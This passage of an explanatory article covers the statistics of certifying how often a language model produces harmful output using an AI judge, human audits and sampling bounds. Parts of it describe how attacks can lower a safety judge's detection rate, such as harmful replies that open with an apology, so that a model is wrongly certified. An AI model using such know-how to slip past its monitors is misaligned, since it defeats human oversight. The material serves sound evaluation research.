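where n is the number of outputs in the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled set. The first term covers chance variation in the judge's flags. The other two cover errors in the estimated TPR and FPR.

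If the judge flags 5.0% of the large set, the model passes. A team that treated the flags as the truth would estimate the failure rate at 5.0%, right at the limit. The model would not pass a test of the same kind using only the 1,000 human labels either, because the failure rate estimated from those labels is 4.0% and that test requires less than 3.9%.

#### The cost of not knowing the judge's error rates

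Nearly all of the safety margin in this example comes from uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. If the team knew those rates exactly, the flag limit would be 5.8% instead of 5.3%, and the test would pass most models with a true failure rate up to about 4.9%, instead of about 4.3%. To reduce the margin, the team needs more human labels. Labelling more outputs with the judge would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the limit at 5.3%.

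Feng and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. As the judge labels more outputs, the chance of rejecting a safe model falls to zero if the judge's error rates are known, but not if they are estimated. The team testing the model can reject fewer safe models by assuming a range for the error rates, for example that the true positive rate is at least 0.9, but it may lose the guarantee if the assumption is wrong.

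A small human-labelled set can also make the test give the wrong result. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier mislabelled 41% of a collection of tweets, above the limit of 30%. The human-labelled set had only 25 tweets. The classifier had labelled 17 of them correctly, but by bad luck the judge flagged 9 of those 17, so the estimated FPR was 53%. This raised the flag limit to 46%. The judge flagged 45% of the large set, so the classifier passed.

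The test allows for such accidents in about 5% of cases. The formula is less reliable when there are very few harmful examples. If the judge flags all five harmful outputs in a small set, the estimated TPR is 1, and the formula adds no margin for error in that estimate. But a judge with a TPR of 0.55 would also flag all five about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for very small sets and rare failures, and suggest exact methods for these cases.

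#### When the judge is worth using

Since the test needs human labels anyway, the team could use them to measure the failure rate directly. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, adding the judge gives a better chance of certifying a safe model only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α²·TPR(1−TPR)/R + (1−α)²·FPR(1−FPR)/(1−R)] / [R(1−R)],

where R is the true failure rate. In the example, the left side is 0.88 and the right side 0.38, so the judge helps.

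This condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare, because a random human-labelled set then contains few harmful outputs from which to estimate the TPR, and because false alarms outnumber the real failures. For example, suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the model fails half as often as the limit allows. The judge then helps only if the model's failure rate is above about 2%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the FPR would have to be below about 0.045% for the judge to help.

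In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and the replies of an older chat model, Alpaca-7B, the test kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. It did better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference, which usually did better than both, takes the failure rate in the small human-labelled set and adds the judge's flag rate on the large set minus its flag rate on the small one. Feng and colleagues prefer to estimate the TPR and FPR separately because the two rates show how the judge errs. A team that only wants the certificate should probably use prediction-powered inference, provided both sets come from the same source.

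### Certifying that harm is very rare

If a perfect judge flags none of 10,000 random outputs, the model's failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would produce no failures in 10,000 outputs less than 5% of the time. The exact figure, 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this bound to limit how often a judge of factual answers is wrong when it is confident enough to give a verdict.

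If the judge catches only half of all harmful outputs, and the team knows this, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The FPR doesn't affect the bound, because false alarms can only add flags, but a higher FPR makes a sample with no flags less likely. With an FPR of 1 in 10,000, a model that never produces a harmful output would get through 10,000 outputs without a flag only 37% of the time.

The bound also holds only if the team chose its judge and cut-off score before looking at the sample. If the team tried 20 cut-offs and reported one at which the judge flagged nothing, it would have to divide the 5% risk by 20, which doubles the bound. Badshah and colleagues' method searches through many pairs of thresholds, so they report a version with this correction.

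#### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Most judges raise false alarms, and these become the main problem when the limit is stricter. Suppose a team wants to certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and knows that its judge has a TPR of exactly 0.9 and an FPR of exactly 1%. If the model never fails, the judge flags 1% of its outputs. If the model fails once in 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.0001, or 1.0089%, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.0089 percentage points.

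The number of samples needed follows from the standard error. For a model that never fails to have an even chance of passing at the 5% level, 1.645 standard errors must equal that difference:

n = 1.645² × 0.010089 × 0.989911 / 0.000089² ≈ 3.4 million.

A 95% chance of passing would take about 13.6 million samples. Both figures are for a perfectly safe model, so a model that fails once in 20,000 outputs would need more.

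In practice the team has to estimate the FPR. Even with unlimited judge labels, the team would need about 3.4 million human-labeled harmless outputs for a 50% chance of passing, because an error of 0.0089 points in the FPR would be as large as the difference it needs to detect. That is over 100 times as many audits as it would need without a judge, when experts could audit about 30,000 random outputs and certify the model if they found no harm.

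The team can do much better by having experts audit every output that the judge flags. This removes the false alarms, so the team no longer needs to know the FPR. A harmful output then goes unnoticed only if the judge misses it. Suppose the judge screens a random sample of 33,300 outputs and the experts find no harm in the ones it flags. If the TPR is at least 0.9, the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The judge flags about 1% of the sample, so the experts read about 333 outputs.

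| Method | Judge calls | Audits | What the team must know | Chance of passing if the model never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample | 0 | 30,000 | Nothing about the judge | 100% |
| Count flags, error rates known | 3.4 million | 0 | Exact TPR and FPR | 50% |
| Count flags, error rates estimated | Unlimited | 3.4 million | Nothing in advance | 50% |
| Audit every flag | 33,300 | About 333 | TPR is at least 0.9 | 100% |

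At one cent per judge call and $10 per audit, the last method costs about $3,700 and the first about $300,000.

The TPR is now the weak point. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least 0.9, the team needs 29 harmful outputs, and the judge must flag all of them (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). If the model produces one harmful output in 100,000, the team would have to sample about 2.9 million outputs at random to get 29 harmful ones. The team could instead take harmful outputs from a red-teaming search.

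### Why searched outputs can't replace random samples

A red team can't certify a model's failure rate from the share of harmful outputs in an adaptive search, because that share depends on where the team searched. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 ordinary outputs. A good search of 10,000 outputs may concentrate on a trick that works half the time and collect 5,000 harmful outputs. These are excellent evidence for the second claim, but they don't show that the model fails half the time in ordinary use.

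A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a low failure rate either. It may have tried only role-play prompts when the model's weakness is in plain questions about chemistry. The 10,000 outputs also aren't independent, because each new prompt depends on earlier results. If most of the outputs come from rewordings of three prompts, the search may have tested little more than those three, so the 0.03% bound doesn't apply.

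If the team knows how much more likely the search made each output, it can correct for this by weighting the outputs, as in importance sampling. It can instead make the attack part of the stated source. To do this, it fixes the attack's procedure in advance, runs it separately on randomly chosen requests, and counts each complete run as one sample. It can then certify how often this attack succeeds on requests of this kind, but not how often other attacks would.

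#### The judge's error rates can change too

Even when the sampling is right, the judge may be less accurate on outputs from an attack than on the ordinary outputs on which experts measured its TPR and FPR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports judges with near-chance accuracy, which shows how large the difference can be.

In the earlier example, the team estimated a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.0125, and set its flag limit at 5.3%. Suppose it uses the same limit to certify the model under an attack whose harmful outputs open with an apology, and the judge catches only half of these. If 8% of the attacked outputs are harmful, the judge flags 0.5 × 8% of all outputs correctly and 0.0125 × 92% wrongly, a total of 5.15%. This is below the flag limit, so the model would be certified as meeting a 5% limit on its failure rate when the true rate is 8%. A larger sample would make this wrong result more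 likely.

An increase in the FPR is less dangerous, because it makes the test reject safe models. But both rates can change at once, especially under an attack optimized to exploit the judge's errors. If a search keeps only flagged outputs, every harmless output it keeps is a false positive, so the FPR among those outputs is 100%, however low it was in the original sample.

For the same reason, the 29 harmful outputs from a search may give the wrong TPR for ordinary use. If the search kept only outputs that the judge had flagged, the judge will flag all 29 again, whatever its real TPR. Outputs that experts found without the judge's help are better, but they may still differ in style or subject from the harmful outputs that ordinary users would encounter.

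### Correcting the reported rate

A team may want to report an estimate of the failure rate instead of a pass or a fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In terms of harm, it is

failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This calculation inverts the conversion in *Noisy but Valid*. With the numbers from the first example, the estimate is (0.05 − 0.0125)/0.9375, or 4.0%. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the large set and the human-labelled set, which here is about 3.2% to 4.9%. In simulations with 200 human labels, such intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected flag rate almost never did.

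Unlike prediction-powered inference, the formula works even when the human-labelled set contains a different share of harmful outputs from the large set, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the human-labelled set. Suppose the experts deliberately label equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs to measure the TPR well. In that set 50% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags 48.1%, so prediction-powered inference would add 1.9 points to the large set's flag rate of 5.0% and report 6.9%. The formula would still give 4.0%. A team using the formula can therefore reuse one human-labelled set for several rounds of testing, even if the failure rate changes.

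All of this depends on the TPR and FPR being the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be, for example if length or style affects the judge and the sets differ in these. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results. A new attack may still change the judge's accuracy in a way that no existing group captures.

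The correction also doesn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone when half the outputs are harmful, and 99% of the time when 1% are harmful. Lee and colleagues tested seven recent judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

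### Audits chosen at random as the evidence comes in

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, avoid relying on the judge's error rates at all. Their method handles random outputs one at a time:

1. One or more judges score the next output.
2. The method sets a probability of auditing it, based on the scores and on earlier audits. The probability never falls below a fixed minimum.
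3. A random draw decides whether an expert audits the output.
4. The method updates the range of plausible failure rates, dividing each audit result by the probability of that audit.
5. The team stops when the range is narrow enough.

The weights correct for selective auditing, as in the procedure of Ao and colleagues. The method sets every audit probability itself, so the probabilities are known and the weighted result is right on average, even if the judges are badly biased or all make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues prove that the guarantee needs no assumption about the judges' accuracy, although good judges do make the range narrower.

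The range also stays valid however often the team checks it. With an ordinary 95% interval, each check is another chance to be misled, and a team that checks after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one interval that excludes the true failure rate. Gao and colleagues prevent this with imaginary bets. For every possible failure rate, a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method drops each rate as soon as its gambler reaches $20.

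In one simulation, three judges shared a blind spot covering about 8% of cases. The method kept its guarantee and still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to ten percentage points, while the best alternative needed about 1,100.

The method learns from earlier audits which kinds of cases have human labels that are hard to predict, and audits those more often. In the simulations, auditing where the judges disagreed with each other did markedly worse than auditing at random, presumably because judges with a shared blind spot don't disagree about it.

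The method still requires random outputs from the stated source, so it can't turn the results of an adaptive search into a failure rate. A range of ten percentage points is also far too wide for rare harm. A method that assumes nothing about the judge must allow for a judge that misses every harmful output. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 30,000 audits of outputs the judge did not flag, as many as without a judge. The 333 audits in the table are enough only if the team can justify a TPR of 0.9 for the kind of harm it fears most.
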